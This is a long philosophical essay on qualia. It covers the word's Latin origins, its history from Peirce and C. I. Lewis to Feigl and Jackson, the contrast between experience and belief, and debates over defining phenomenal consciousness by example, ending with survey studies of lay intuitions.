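# Qualia as the ways things seem: the word, its definitions, and the contrast with belief

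## What the word "qualia" is used for

Qualia are the felt or sensory qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a headache, the taste of a wine, or the red that an evening sky seems to have. The singular is "quale". The word is used mainly in the philosophy of mind, where it appears in arguments about whether a physical science of the brain could ever explain consciousness. Most people who meet the word already know what it refers to, though few could say exactly what that is. A quale is easier to identify if we take an ordinary experience and set aside everything else about it.

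### Three cases

A headache has a cause, perhaps dehydration or tense neck muscles. It makes the sufferer groan, draw the curtains and look for aspirin. It also makes her believe that something is wrong with her, perhaps that she drank too much last night, and want the pain to stop. And it hurts, in a dull or throbbing way, behind one eye or all over. Only this feeling is the quale. Amy Kind, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, divides pain into much the same parts and explains why the division matters to philosophers. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so they can define pain by what causes it, the behaviour it produces, and the resulting beliefs and desires. Their critics reply that a creature could conceivably satisfy the whole definition and feel nothing.

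When someone sips wine, acids, alcohol and aromatic compounds reach receptors in her mouth and nose. She swallows, grimaces or holds out her glass for more. She may believe that the wine is a Riesling and that the restaurant charges too much for it. A novice may believe neither, but the wine still tastes of something to him.

A red evening sky is a less clear case than a headache. In the evening, the air scatters much of the short-wavelength sunlight before it reaches the eye, so mostly long-wavelength light arrives. A walker stops, reaches for her phone and believes that the sky is red. There is also the way the sky looks to her. An ache seems to be in the head of the person who has it, but the red seems to be in the sky, and philosophers disagree about whether the quality she notices belongs to her experience or to the thing she sees. Describing it as the red that the sky "seems to have"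 leaves that question open for now.

### "Something it is like"

An experience here means a mental state that there is something it is like to be in. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, lists four sorts: perceptions, such as seeing green or tasting liquorice; bodily sensations, such as itches and hunger; felt emotions, such as grief and jealousy; and felt moods, such as boredom and elation. Some philosophers would add conscious thoughts. What it is like for someone to have an experience is its *phenomenal character*. In Tye's example, a person in a paint store looks at a bright turquoise patch. Looking at a dull brown one would have a very different phenomenal character for her. In its broad sense, "qualia" means phenomenal character, or the qualities that make it up, and a philosopher who uses the word this way assumes nothing further about their nature.

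Thomas Nagel (1974) popularized the phrase "something it is like" in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, an article that does not contain the word "qualia". Nagel applied the phrase to whole organisms. On his account, a creature has conscious mental states exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism". He chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, and because most of them find their way by echolocation, a sense unlike any that humans have. A person can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in her mouth at dusk. But she would be imagining what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

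The "like" in "what it is like" can be misread as asking for a comparison, as when someone asks what a mango is like and is told it is a bit like a peach. Nagel warned against this reading in a footnote, and glossed his phrase as "how it is for the subject himself". The philosopher David Lewis also had a good argument against it. Someone who has tasted neither Vegemite nor Marmite can be told that they taste alike, but she will be no nearer to knowing what it is like to taste Vegemite. Jonathan Farrell's *‘What it is Like’ Talk is not Technical Talk* (2016) gives another argument. Philosophers often remark that there is nothing it is like to be a zombie, an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. If "like" meant "similar to", the remark would be plainly false, because the zombie is similar to the person in every respect except having experiences.

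Farrell also denies that the phrase is philosophers' jargon. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1926 that we know what it is like to see a star, and Farrell found writers outside philosophy using the same construction as early as 1891. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks the writer Trigorin what it is like to be famous, and then what sensations it gives him. A newcomer therefore needs no special training to follow Nagel's phrase, because she has always used it in ordinary speech.

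D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, keep a form of the comparison by distinguishing two readings of "resembles". On the first, "Alice resembles a member of the basketball team" means that there is a particular player whom she resembles. On the second, it means that she has features typical of team members, which she could have even if the team did not exist. Read the second way, "there is something it is like to have a toothache" requires only that having a toothache has some property that matters in the context, not that there is something else it resembles. This is close to what opponents of the comparison wanted to say. Nagel and Lewis were right about the first reading, but their arguments do not apply to the second.

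"Some property" is rather broad, however, since a toothache may also have the property of falling on a Tuesday. Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of ‘What it’s like’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, had proposed a narrower reading, in which such sentences report how an event affects someone. This explains why we can ask what it is like for Mary when Bill goes bungee jumping, if Mary is the one who gets anxious. It also fits Nagel's gloss, in which the subject for whom things are a certain way is central.

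### Introspection, propositions and content

A person learns about the phenomenal character of her experiences by *introspection*, which means attending to her own present mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that nearly every philosophical account accepts. The process must aim at judgements about a mind, not the outside world; the mind must be one's own; and the mental states must be current or only just past. If I learn that I am angry by seeing my face in a mirror, I have not introspected, because I could learn of anybody's anger that way. I introspect when I judge that I have a pain that feels as though it were in my toe, but if I judge that something is pinching the toe, I am making a claim about my foot. Cognitive scientists use the word in a similar way. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, defines it as the ability to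 access one's own mental life, together with the results of doing so, and contrasts it with perception, which connects us with the world.

On most accounts, introspection produces a belief or judgement about one's own mind. A headache, for example, seems to be different from the judgement "I have a headache".

To say what a belief is, we need the notion of a *proposition*, which is what a "that" clause expresses and what can be true or false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. Philosophers also use propositions for several other purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) questions whether any single kind of thing could serve them all. Here it matters only that propositions can be believed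 and can be false. Sanchez, a character in the reference article *Propositional Attitudes*, believes that his grandmother smothers him with kisses. If she does not, no fact matches his belief, but he still believes something, namely a false proposition.

A *propositional attitude* is a mental state in which someone takes a stance towards a proposition, such as Sally's fear that it will rain. Belief is the standard example.

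The last term is *representational content*, which is how a mental state presents things as being. Kind's belief that there is a hummingbird in the garden presents the garden as having a hummingbird in it, and the content is accurate if the bird is there. Visual experiences can have content too. When a piano looks to have a certain shape, colour and texture, the experience conveys these features to the person looking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception*. If the experience is partly an illusion, the piano lacks some of these features, but the experience has still conveyed something. Kind reports that philosophers traditionally took itches as model cases of states that represent nothing, since an itch on the shoulder does not seem to be *about* anything. Representationalists, who hold that phenomenal character is or depends on representational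 content, answer that itches and pains may represent damage to the body. It would therefore be a mistake to assume from the start that experiences, unlike beliefs, have no content.

### Two contrasts with belief

Writers on qualia commonly explain them by contrasting them with propositional attitudes. This is useful, but it covers two contrasts, which short summaries often conflate.

One contrast is between an experience, such as a headache, and a belief on any subject, such as that a coffee mug is on the desk, that snow is white, or that last night's wine was a mistake. This is the usual division of mental states into qualitative ones, such as pains and tickles, and contentful ones, such as thoughts and desires. *Propositional Attitudes* notes that it is unclear whether the two classes together cover the whole mind, and whether they exclude each other. Seeing a red sky seems to belong to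 both. So does anger that someone has burgled the house, and Tye treats this anger as a compound of an experience and a judgement.

The other contrast is between an experience and a belief about that experience, such as a headache and the sufferer's belief that her head aches. Nagel drew this contrast in another footnote, where he explained why the subjective character of experience is not the same as whatever we cannot be wrong about. His reasons were that we can be wrong about our experiences, and that animals without language and thought have experiences but no beliefs about them. Both reasons are open to challenge, but if they are sound, an experience can occur without any belief about it, and a belief about an experience can be false.

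Most propositional attitudes are not beliefs about experience. Sally's fear is about the weather, and the belief in the mug example is about a coffee mug. It is therefore a mistake to contrast qualia with propositional attitudes and then describe those attitudes as beliefs about experience.

The slip matters because evidence for one contrast may not support the other. It is easy to show that an ache differs from a belief about last night's wine, but to ache might still simply be to judge that one aches. The experience would then be a belief with an unusual subject matter. Conversely, a philosopher might hold that seeing a red sky consists in coming to believe that the sky is red. She would reject the first contrast, at least for vision, but could keep the second by insisting that this belief about the sky is distinct from any belief about her own seeing.

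### Affirming and denying qualia

People who say that there are qualia and people who say that there are none often mean different things by the word. Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a broad sense from three stricter ones, which require qualia to have further features, such as being intrinsic to the experience, being impossible to describe, or being something their owner cannot be mistaken about. He advises caution when a philosopher claims to oppose qualia, because one can reject the strict senses and accept the broad one. If one person says "there are no qualia", meaning that no experience has indescribable, non-physical properties, and another says "of course there are", meaning that headaches hurt, both may be right. Tye gives Daniel Dennett as an example of someone who uses the word in the strictest sense, but Dennett introduced it as an unfamiliar term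 for "the ways things seem to us", which sounds like the broad sense.

Some disagreement remains even after everyone has defined their terms. Illusionists hold that experiences seem to have phenomenal qualities but do not have them. The weak version rejects only qualia in the strict senses. The strong version rejects phenomenal character itself, which means we are wrong even to think that we undergo experiences. Tye finds this hard to take seriously. It can be difficult to tell which version an author holds. Keith Frankish, one of the leading illusionists, sometimes seems to deny only that introspection acquaints us with special, private qualities. He also describes consciousness as being related to the world in various informational and reactive ways, which suggests that he thinks it exists. Elsewhere he appears to deny consciousness without qualification, and on balance Tye reads him as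 a strong illusionist.

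## From the Latin "qualis" to a term in the philosophy of mind

People who disagree about whether qualia exist sometimes also disagree about what would have them. This is partly because "quale" has meant different things at different times, including a thing that has a quality, the quality itself, a feature of something present to the mind, and a feature of an experience.

### The Latin and English words

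"Qualis" is a Latin adjective meaning "of what kind", and its ending changes to match the noun it describes. "Quale" is the neuter singular and "qualia" the neuter plural. "Vinum" (wine) is neuter, so a Roman would ask "quale vinum?" about one wine and "qualia vina?" about several. Latin speakers could also use a neuter adjective without a noun, much as English speakers talk of "the unknown".

"Quality" has the same root, but it began as a translation from Greek. Plato formed the noun "poiotes", roughly "what-kind-ness", from "poios", the Greek for "of what kind". In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes a theory on which whiteness arises only when a thing and a perceiver's eye act on each other, and he remarks that Theodorus may find the word "poiotes" outlandish. Some three centuries later, Cicero needed a Latin equivalent for his dialogue *Academica* (45 BC, translated by H. Rackham in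 1933) and made "qualitas" from "qualis". His speaker, Varro, asks his friends to put up with the new word and points out that "poiotes" was a philosophers' word even among the Greeks.

In Cicero's *Academica*, Varro explains a theory of physics in which formless matter, with no quality of its own, underlies everything. An active force works on this matter and turns it into bodies of definite kinds. Cicero calls these bodies "qualia", which Rackham translates as "qualified". These qualia are therefore material things with particular qualities, and they would exist whether or not anybody perceived them.

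In English, the meaning of *quale* changed from a thing with a quality to the quality itself. Merriam-Webster's *quale* dates the word to 1675, in the sense of a property, such as redness, considered apart from the things that have it. Garg (2016), in *quale*, an entry in a daily newsletter about words, puts the earliest documented use at 1654. Merriam-Webster also lists a second sense, a property as someone experiences it, as distinct from any source it may have in a physical object. Philosophers of mind developed this second sense.

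### Peirce, James and Perry

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, usually gets the credit for bringing the word into modern philosophy, though his early use of it is closer to Cicero's than to ours. In *On a New List of Categories*, presented in 1867 and published in 1868, he looks for the concepts a mind needs to get from a mass of sense impressions to a proposition such as "This stove is black". Peirce calls blackness, which is a pure abstraction, a "ground", and to describe the stove as black is to refer it to that ground. He then defines a quale as "that which refers to a ground". The quale is therefore the stove, considered as black, rather than blackness itself, and the definition doesn't involve feeling. Peirce adds that quality may seem to be something we find in the impression itself, but that such results of introspection are untrustworthy.

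Historians more often quote a different passage, in which Peirce finds a distinctive quale in every combination of sensations, in every day and every week, and "a peculiar quale to my whole personal consciousness". In *The origins of qualia*, Crane (2000) dates this passage to 1866 and treats it as the first use of the word in something like its modern sense. Many other writers give the same date, but it is about thirty years too early. The passage, paragraph 223 in the sixth volume of Peirce's *Collected Papers*, comes from his notes for a series of eight lectures in 1898, when he was writing about what he called "quale-consciousness". Peirce did use "quale" in the 1860s, but for things like stoves, and this earlier use may explain the mistake.

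By 1898 psychologists had been using the word for years, often in discussions of pain or of how we perceive space. William James published an article called *The Spatial Quale* in 1879, and in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890) he wrote that no single quale of sensation could by itself amount to an awareness of position, since position is always relative to something else. The 1898 passage was therefore not the first to apply the word to sensation, but it was new in giving a quale to a whole state of mind, however complex, so that even purple, a mixture of red and blue, has a quale of its own.

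Champagne (2016), in *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?*, connects Peirce's interest in qualia with his category of Firstness, which covers whatever is as it is regardless of anything else. Peirce asked his readers to imagine a state of mind consisting only of a red feeling. He granted that nobody is ever in such a state, but he thought we could still consider the red by itself, through a kind of mental separation he called "prescission". We can separate space from colour in this way, since we all believe that there is uncoloured space between our faces and the wall, but we cannot think of colour without space. Champagne argues that any complex of relations must ultimately relate simple terms, so logic commits us to simple qualities that neither experiment nor introspection could isolate. As he acknowledges, the argument applies to complex things outside the mind as well as inside it, so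 even if it succeeds, it gives us no reason to think that qualia are especially mental.

R. B. Perry, one of a group of American philosophers called the New Realists, wrote of "sensory qualia which are localisable in the body". Crane judges that both James and Perry meant little more by the word than "sensation". This may be slightly unfair to James, who used the word in a title, but neither of them built a theory on it.

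### What Lewis meant by the given

The theory came from C. I. Lewis of Harvard (not the David Lewis of the Vegemite example). He had studied with James and later with Perry, so he had many chances to learn the word. According to Crane, Lewis's *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) is the main source of the word's technical use.

Lewis wanted to keep something from each of two opposed schools. Idealists such as Josiah Royce, another of his teachers, held that all experience involves interpretation. Realists such as Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore held that whatever the mind grasps is independent of the mind. Lewis therefore distinguished what the mind receives from what it adds. For example, he thought of the object in his hand as a pen because he meant to write with it, but he could also think of it as a cylinder if he had a geometry problem to explain, or as a poor buy. An infant could not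 think of it in any of these ways. But something stays the same whatever anyone's interests or thoughts may be, and Lewis called this *the given*.

The given is hard to describe, because any description already interprets it. A description brings it under some category, selects parts of it and relates them to other things. Even dividing it into separate objects takes what Lewis called "an interested mind". Without such a mind there would be only a "specious present", the short stretch of time that seems to be happening now, shading off into past and future. Lewis did not think adults ever experience the given in this pure state. They arrive at the idea of it by starting from ordinary experience and setting the interpretation aside.

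He suggested that the given has qualia. The content of any presentation is either a single quale, such as "the immediacy of redness or loudness", or a complex of several. A presentation is an event that happens only once, but its qualia can recur, and a person can recognize on Thursday a quale she experienced on Monday. Qualia are therefore universals, characters that can occur on many occasions.

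Redness and blueness, as properties of objects, are universals too, but Lewis insisted that they are not qualia. A blue shirt stays blue all night in a dark wardrobe, whereas a quale lasts only while it is presented. The shirt also presents one quale in sunlight, another under a lamp and a third in shadow, though its colour has not changed. Its blueness therefore cannot be identical with any one of these qualia, and must be something more complex. In Lewis's view, the critical realists, a group of his contemporaries, and the English philosopher C. D. Broad had confused the two, which led to the strange notion of "unsensed sensa", appearances that exist without appearing to anyone.

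It also follows that we have no names for qualia. "Blue" names the property that the shirt keeps in the wardrobe. To pick out a quale, we have to use indirect phrases such as "looks blue", which describe the conditions in which it occurs or how it is related to other qualia. Lewis thought that such phrases never convey the quale itself. If another quale replaced it throughout someone's experience (an early version of the inverted spectrum), all the descriptions would still fit, and she would deal with other people as before.

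Lewis held that nobody can be mistaken about a quale, and also that nobody has any knowledge of qualia. These claims seem at first to contradict each other, but both follow from his view of what knowledge is. If I judge that the shirt is blue, I commit myself to how it will look tomorrow, in other lights and to other people, and I may turn out to be wrong. Because I take this risk, my judgement can amount to knowledge. As Lewis put it, "knowledge always transcends the immediately given". Merely having a quale commits me to nothing beyond the present moment, so later experience can neither refute nor confirm it.

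Lewis therefore did not believe that introspection gives us infallible *knowledge* of qualia, though he is easily read that way. The weakest part of his position is his claim that we recognize qualia. A woman who judges that Thursday's quale is the same as Monday's has formed a belief about her experience, and that belief may be wrong because she remembers Monday poorly. Recognition is thus an obvious starting point for attacking the claim that error is impossible, as later critics would do.

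### Envelopes and tomatoes

British philosophers had been discussing something very like the given for almost twenty years. In lectures of 1910–11, Moore asked his audience to look at a white envelope. He told them that they saw a patch of a whitish colour with a certain size and shape, and he proposed to call the colour, size and shape "sense-data". Much later he decided that he should have given the name to the patch itself, because the colour and shape are its properties. H. H. Price, who had attended Moore's lectures in Cambridge, used the example of a tomato in his book *Perception* (1932). When he looked at it, he could doubt whether it was a tomato or a cleverly painted piece of wax, and even whether any material thing was there, but he could not doubt that something red and round was present to his consciousness.

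So far, the red and round thing might simply be the front of the tomato. Crane emphasizes that Moore and Price meant "sense-datum" to be neutral on this point. They took it to be obvious that in having an experience one is aware of something. The claim that sense-data are non-physical, for which the theory became notorious, comes from a further argument. Someone could hallucinate a tomato and have an experience just like Price's. If every experience is an awareness of something, the person hallucinating is also aware of something red and round, and it is not a tomato. Since the two experiences are exactly alike, one might conclude that their objects are of the same sort, and so that Price was not seeing the surface of a tomato either.

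The result was a dispute much like the present one over qualia. G. A. Paul observed in 1936 that some philosophers could not find any sense-data, while others could not understand how anyone could doubt that they existed. Crane thinks the two sides were talking past each other, since the believers meant that experience is always of something, and the doubters meant that they had never come across a non-physical tomato-shaped object. This diagnosis is persuasive, but it does not fully settle the dispute, because even the believers' modest claim can be denied, as C. J. Ducasse did in 1942. He held that to sense blue is to sense in a certain way, "bluely", much as to dance gracefully is to dance in a certain way. A graceful dancer is not related to a further object, her gracefulness, and on Ducasse's view someone who senses blue need not be related to a blue patch.

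Lewis did not follow Ducasse, but it is harder to decide whether his qualia were properties of sense-data. His student Roderick Firth called him a sense-datum theorist, and Crane concludes that it would not be misleading to call the given a sense-datum and qualia its properties. Crane is more guarded in a later survey, *A Short History of Philosophical Theories of Consciousness in the 20th Century*. He follows M. G. F. Martin, who pointed out that the sense-datum theorists held that to sense something is already to know it, a view Lewis rejected. Crane writes there that Lewis did not regard the sensory material of consciousness as an object of awareness.

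These two readings are hard to reconcile. If qualia characterize an object of which we are aware, they are not properties of the experience. Otherwise, they were already close to being properties of experience in 1929. Lewis gives some support to each. He described qualia as recognizable characters of the given and allowed that the given might exist outside the mind. But he also wrote that qualia make up the presentation, which is an event and so sounds very much like an experience.

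### Goodman and Feigl

Nelson Goodman used the word differently in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), where he tried to construct a description of the whole world from appearances, with qualia as the basic elements. These include colours, places in the visual field, and times. A momentary spot of colour consists of one of each occurring together, and lasting public objects are combinations of a great many such items. Goodman's qualia are the parts of which everything else consists, so they do not need something else to have them. He also thought that one could equally well begin with physical objects, and that the choice between the two systems was one of language, not of fact. His qualia therefore posed no problem for physics. Neither he nor Lewis used the notion to ask how the mind relates to the body.

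Herbert Feigl did ask this, in his long essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958). Besides Lewis, he drew on the behaviourist psychologist E. C. Tolman, who in 1932 had introduced the phrase "raw feels" for whatever there is to a sensation beyond what a creature can discriminate and expect. Tolman thought psychologists could never discover whether your raw feels resemble mine, or even whether there are any, and left the question to logic and metaphysics. Feigl adopted the phrase and, as Crane notes, treated raw feels and qualia as the same thing.

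Unlike Lewis, Feigl held that we do know qualia, by acquaintance, which means by having them. This made a new argument possible. If having a certain quale is a way of knowing something, we can ask whether a person who knew all the physical facts but had never had it would be missing some knowledge. Feigl developed this line of thought without concluding that physicalism is false. Frank Jackson drew that conclusion in 1982, using the story of Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room and then sees something red for the first time. She seems to learn what it is like to see red, so the physical facts were not all the facts. Under Lewis's definition, the argument could not have started, because seeing red would have given Mary a new quale but no new knowledge.

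Jackson called himself a "qualia freak", and by his time the word belonged to the debate about physicalism. *Is there anything it is like to be a bat?*, an essay critical of that debate, describes "quale" as a term introduced to signify the alleged qualitative character of experience. This fits Jackson's generation well enough, but it leaves out earlier uses of the term and suggests that Lewis and Goodman were taking part in a debate that began after their books came out.

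### How qualia became properties of experiences

Most philosophers who discuss Mary assume that she learns about a property of her experience. Crane does not find this obvious. When someone first tastes retsina, a Greek wine flavoured with pine resin, it is at least as natural to say that she has learned something about the wine as about her experience. Similarly, Mary may have learned something about the colour red that nobody can learn except by seeing it. The choice between these readings does not affect how well the argument against physicalism works.

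Daniel Dennett offered two explanations of why philosophers place qualia in experience. One was that when physics shows redness to be less simple than it looks, people keep the idea of a simple redness and locate it in the head instead. Crane objects that weight also turned out to depend on a thing's relations to other things, yet nobody has felt the need to locate intrinsic weight somewhere else. Dennett also suspected that people see qualia as the mind's last defence against science, but many convinced physicalists believe in qualia and have no wish for such a defence.

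Crane's own explanation is that philosophers came to treat qualia as properties of experience by elimination. If there is a quality that we can know only through experience, it does not seem to be a property of physical objects. The colours we see look simple, while the surface properties responsible for them are complicated, and two people looking at the same object might conceivably experience different qualities. Lewis had reasoned in much the same way, but he could still assign the quality to the given, and Price could assign it to a sense-datum. Later philosophers no longer believed in objects for which science had no place, so they could assign the quality only to the experience.

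This account does better than Dennett's explanations. Physicalists had the strongest reasons to reject sense-data, so on this account their belief in experiential qualia is unsurprising. It also explains how the same people could think sense-data absurd and qualia undeniable, since they had kept the properties but rejected the objects once thought to have them.

The dates fit less well, because the idea that sensory qualities belong to the experience is older than the collapse of sense-data. Moore considered it in 1903 and rejected it, arguing that an awareness of blue would then have to be a blue awareness. Tolman's raw feels were already "subjective suffusions in the mind" in 1932, and Ducasse published his proposal while sense-data were still respectable. Feigl equated raw feels with "hard data of the immediately given", so he was still talking about the given when he turned qualia into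 a problem for the mind-body relation. The fall of sense-data can explain why this way of thinking became the usual one, but not where it came from.

Crane, in a later survey, identifies behaviourism as another influence. The behaviourists persuaded a generation of psychologists that they could study learning and action without mentioning consciousness, and the cognitive scientists who replaced them largely continued to do so. Anyone who accepted this division but still believed that headaches hurt would be inclined to think of consciousness as what was left over, something private and inexpressible that could be missing while thought and belief continued as usual. Crane calls this the "phenomenal residue" conception and sees its first traces in Lewis. This explanation seems to me compatible with the argument by elimination. It accounts for the raw feels, which the argument leaves out, and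 a residue of this kind would naturally belong to the creature's own states, since the properties of the things around it had already been used to explain its behaviour.

Bodily sensations are a further difficulty for the argument by elimination. Moore and Price took their best-known examples from sight, where the quality could belong either to the experience or to an object, such as an envelope or a tomato. A headache involves no such object, except perhaps the head. Nobody had to stop believing in non-physical objects before deciding that the throbbing belongs to the pain. Once philosophers had begun to use "qualia" for both the hurt of a headache and the look of a tomato, they may simply have assumed that the look belongs to the experience, because the same had seemed obvious of the hurt. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why so few of them noticed that they were taking a further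 step.

The elimination also leaves a choice open, as Crane recognizes. W. G. Lycan agrees that Mary's kind of quality is in some sense a property of experience, but he holds that a quale is a property that the experience *represents* something as having. When someone sees a tomato, the quale is the red that her visual sensation represents the tomato as having. If she is hallucinating, there may be nothing that has this red. Her experience has it only as part of its content, in the way that a belief that it is raining has rain as part of its content. Ned Block, by contrast, takes qualia to be intrinsic, non-representational features of experiences. Lycan claims to be following C. I. Lewis and translating the given into modern terms. Block's qualia have more in common with Ducasse's ways of sensing.

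Crane sides with Lycan because he thinks representation preserves what was right in the sense-datum theory, that experience seems to present us with something. He also suggests that we might do better to stop talking about qualia in experience, since most people now associate the word with Block's view. I don't think the history justifies going that far. Lewis and Price did begin from the thought that something is given to us, and Block's conception is not the only one with a claim to the word. But the early writers could have been wrong about experience, and they were mostly thinking about seeing.

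The Latin does not settle what a quale is a quality of. A Roman who asked "quale vinum?" was asking about the wine, but "quale?" alone means only "of what kind?", and a listener would have to guess what it was about. The walker looking at the evening sky can answer "red" without saying whether the sky is red, whether something given to her is red, or whether "red" describes the kind of experience she is having.

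## Defining qualia by example and by special properties

We can define "quale" by example, without first deciding what has the quality. We list clear cases, such as the hurt of a headache and the taste of a wine, and trust the listener to see what they have in common. Most introductions to qualia begin this way. Amy Kind's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, opens with a stubbed toe, a sip of fresh coffee and the Northern Lights. Other writers state the properties that anything must have to count as a quale, such as being private or impossible to describe. Accepting such a definition commits us to more, and two people who agree about every example may still disagree about the definition.

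### Pointing at the obvious

When Ned Block had to explain in 1978 what philosophers mean by "qualitative states", he half jokingly borrowed the reply that Louis Armstrong supposedly gave when asked to define jazz: "If you got to ask, you ain't never gonna get to know." People learn what jazz is by hearing it, and a definition would hardly help someone who hasn't.

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, quotes the joke as a perfect example of what is wrong with talk of qualia. He gives examples himself, including the way a glass of milk looks at sunset and the way it sounds as one swallows, but he objects to the assumption that after a few examples everyone knows what they are talking about. He compares "qualia" with "élan vital", a name for the special force that supposedly made living things alive. A biologist could call DNA "élan vital" today, but that would be foolish, and no biologist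 would assume that the old idea was harmless until refuted. Dennett wants people who appeal to private, subjective properties to prove first that they are not making a mistake.

The comparison is a little unfair to Block. People used élan vital to explain life, whereas qualia, as Crane observes, are meant to be the data that a theory of consciousness explains. But this makes the disagreement about qualia more puzzling. Philosophers who believe in numbers usually do so to help explain mathematics, which everybody accepts, and it is no surprise that other philosophers prefer a different explanation. How things seem to us, however, should itself be something everybody accepts. Yet Block finds it obvious that visual experiences have qualia, while Michael Tye and Gilbert Harman reflect on the same kind of experience and find it obvious that it has none. Either somebody is badly wrong about his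 own experience, or they are not all talking about the same thing.

G. E. Moore had run into this problem with sense-data. His example of a white envelope had not convinced everyone, so in 1925 he tried another. He told readers to look at their right hand and pick out something they would naturally take to be part of its surface, but that might, on reflection, turn out to be something else. He called things of that sort sense-data. O. K. Bouwsma objected in 1942 that a reader who follows these instructions will pick out the surface of her hand. She has no reason to doubt that it is the surface unless she already thinks of it as something that might not be, and so already has Moore's idea of a sense-datum.

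Crane thinks Bouwsma missed the point. Philosophers had long argued about whether what we see in such a case is the surface of the hand, and a reader can follow the argument if she understands what the phrase "what we see" refers to. Moore was asking only for that understanding. This is a fair answer to Bouwsma, though not to Ducasse, who denied that sensing needs an object.

Defining qualia by pointing to examples raises a similar difficulty. If we tell someone to attend to her headache, she may attend to a place behind her left eye, to how much she dislikes the pain, or to how it feels. More headaches will not help her choose among these, and she also needs to know what does not count as a quale.

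### Schwitzgebel's lists

Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016) supplies the missing counterexamples. He is defining "phenomenal consciousness", but he treats "qualia" as a near-synonym, which is correct if "qualia" is used in its broad sense. He doubts that anything other than a definition by example would work at present. The concept of consciousness has no agreed parts, so we can't break it down the way we can the concept of a rectangle. Researchers also disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything, so we can't define it by its function, as we can define a heart as the organ that pumps blood. And a synonym such as "what-it's-like-ness" leaves us with the same questions as the original word.

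Schwitzgebel asks his readers to produce their own examples of phenomenal consciousness. They can press their palms against their closed eyes until colours appear, picture the Eiffel Tower, imagine the tune of "Happy Birthday", or remember a sudden fright on the road. He adds cravings for dessert, dreams, and the similar states of other people. His counterexamples include the growth of fingernails and the absorption of fats in the gut, but also several things that are mental or close to it. Most people have no experience of their readiness to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" until someone mentions the sum. They also have no experience of a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, or of a picture that an experimenter flashes for a few milliseconds and then masks, even if the picture affects what they do next. Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature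 that the examples share and the counterexamples lack.

Many features would fit the lists equally well, such as being conscious and within thirty miles of the Earth's surface. Schwitzgebel grants this, but replies that definition by example always relies on a cooperative audience. If he drew rectangles for his eight-year-old daughter on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, she could in principle conclude that "rectangle" means a rectangular thing on the left, but in practice she wouldn't. Definition by example works when one category is so much more natural than the others that people will choose it without trying to be clever.

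He assumes nothing else about the feature. It need not be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or beyond the reach of physics, and he suspects that conscious experiences in general are none of these. But he does require the definition to have what he calls "wonderfulness". It must leave room to wonder, at least for a moment, how consciousness is related to any particular physical or functional process. For example, a person who has understood the definition can still ask whether a snail feels anything when a finger touches its eyestalk, whereas the answer would obviously be yes if "conscious" just meant "sensitive to touch".

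Schwitzgebel was responding to a challenge from Keith Frankish, who had asked for a conception of phenomenal consciousness that is free of dubious theory yet substantial enough for an illusionist to deny. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, replied that Schwitzgebel's definition met only the first condition, because it assumes so little that illusionists can accept it. They agree that aches, images and dreams exist, that we can recognize them in ourselves, and that they may well share a feature. But Frankish thinks this feature is a set of introspectable properties that dispose us to *judge* that the states have phenomenal qualities. He does think Schwitzgebel achieved something more useful than he was attempting, namely a neutral description of what theories of consciousness should explain.

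Schwitzgebel had anticipated part of this reply. He said that a disposition to make such judgements was not the feature he meant, since we can wonder whether snails are conscious without supposing that they judge anything about their experiences. This shows that the two ideas are different, but not that they pick out different features, since we can also wonder whether water is H₂O. Schwitzgebel allows that science may find his feature to be functional, so he cannot use the definition alone to exclude Frankish's candidate. But if that candidate turned out to be correct, it is not obvious that we should call phenomenal consciousness an illusion. We might equally say that we had found out what it is. Frankish accepts that the term could be used this way, but he expects that realists would not want to.

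### A robot that sees red

Schwitzgebel's method assumes that, for people in general, one obvious category fits his examples. Experimental philosophers, who test such claims with surveys, had already gathered evidence that seems to count against this assumption. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) asked whether philosophers and ordinary people conceive of experience in the same way. They reasoned that if the phenomenal character of experience is obvious to everyone, people without philosophical training should treat seeing red and feeling pain alike, since both are standard examples.

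Participants read a story about either a human being or Jimmy, a simple robot that looks nothing like a person. In one version, the agent completed a task that required finding the red box among red, blue and green ones and putting it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gave the agent an electric shock, and the agent did not try to move it again. The experimenters then asked "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", with answers from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* reports that lay people's average rating was 5.15 for the robot seeing red and 2.54 for it feeling pain. Philosophers' average rating for the robot seeing red was 3.48, about half a point below "not sure".

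If lay people had a familiar category that included both pain and seeing red, and thought that robots were incapable of anything in it, they should have given two low answers. Sytsma and Machery concluded that the philosophers' category is not the ordinary one. They suggested that people attend instead to valence, or whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later abandoned this explanation. According to Wyrwa's *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022), Sytsma now thinks that most people take colours to be in objects and pains to be in injured parts of the body, so they regard neither as a feature of the mind. A survey by Reuter and Sytsma supports the claim about pain. They described a wounded soldier who shows no sign of pain until the battle is over, and 70.2 per cent of participants said that during the battle he had a pain but did not feel it.

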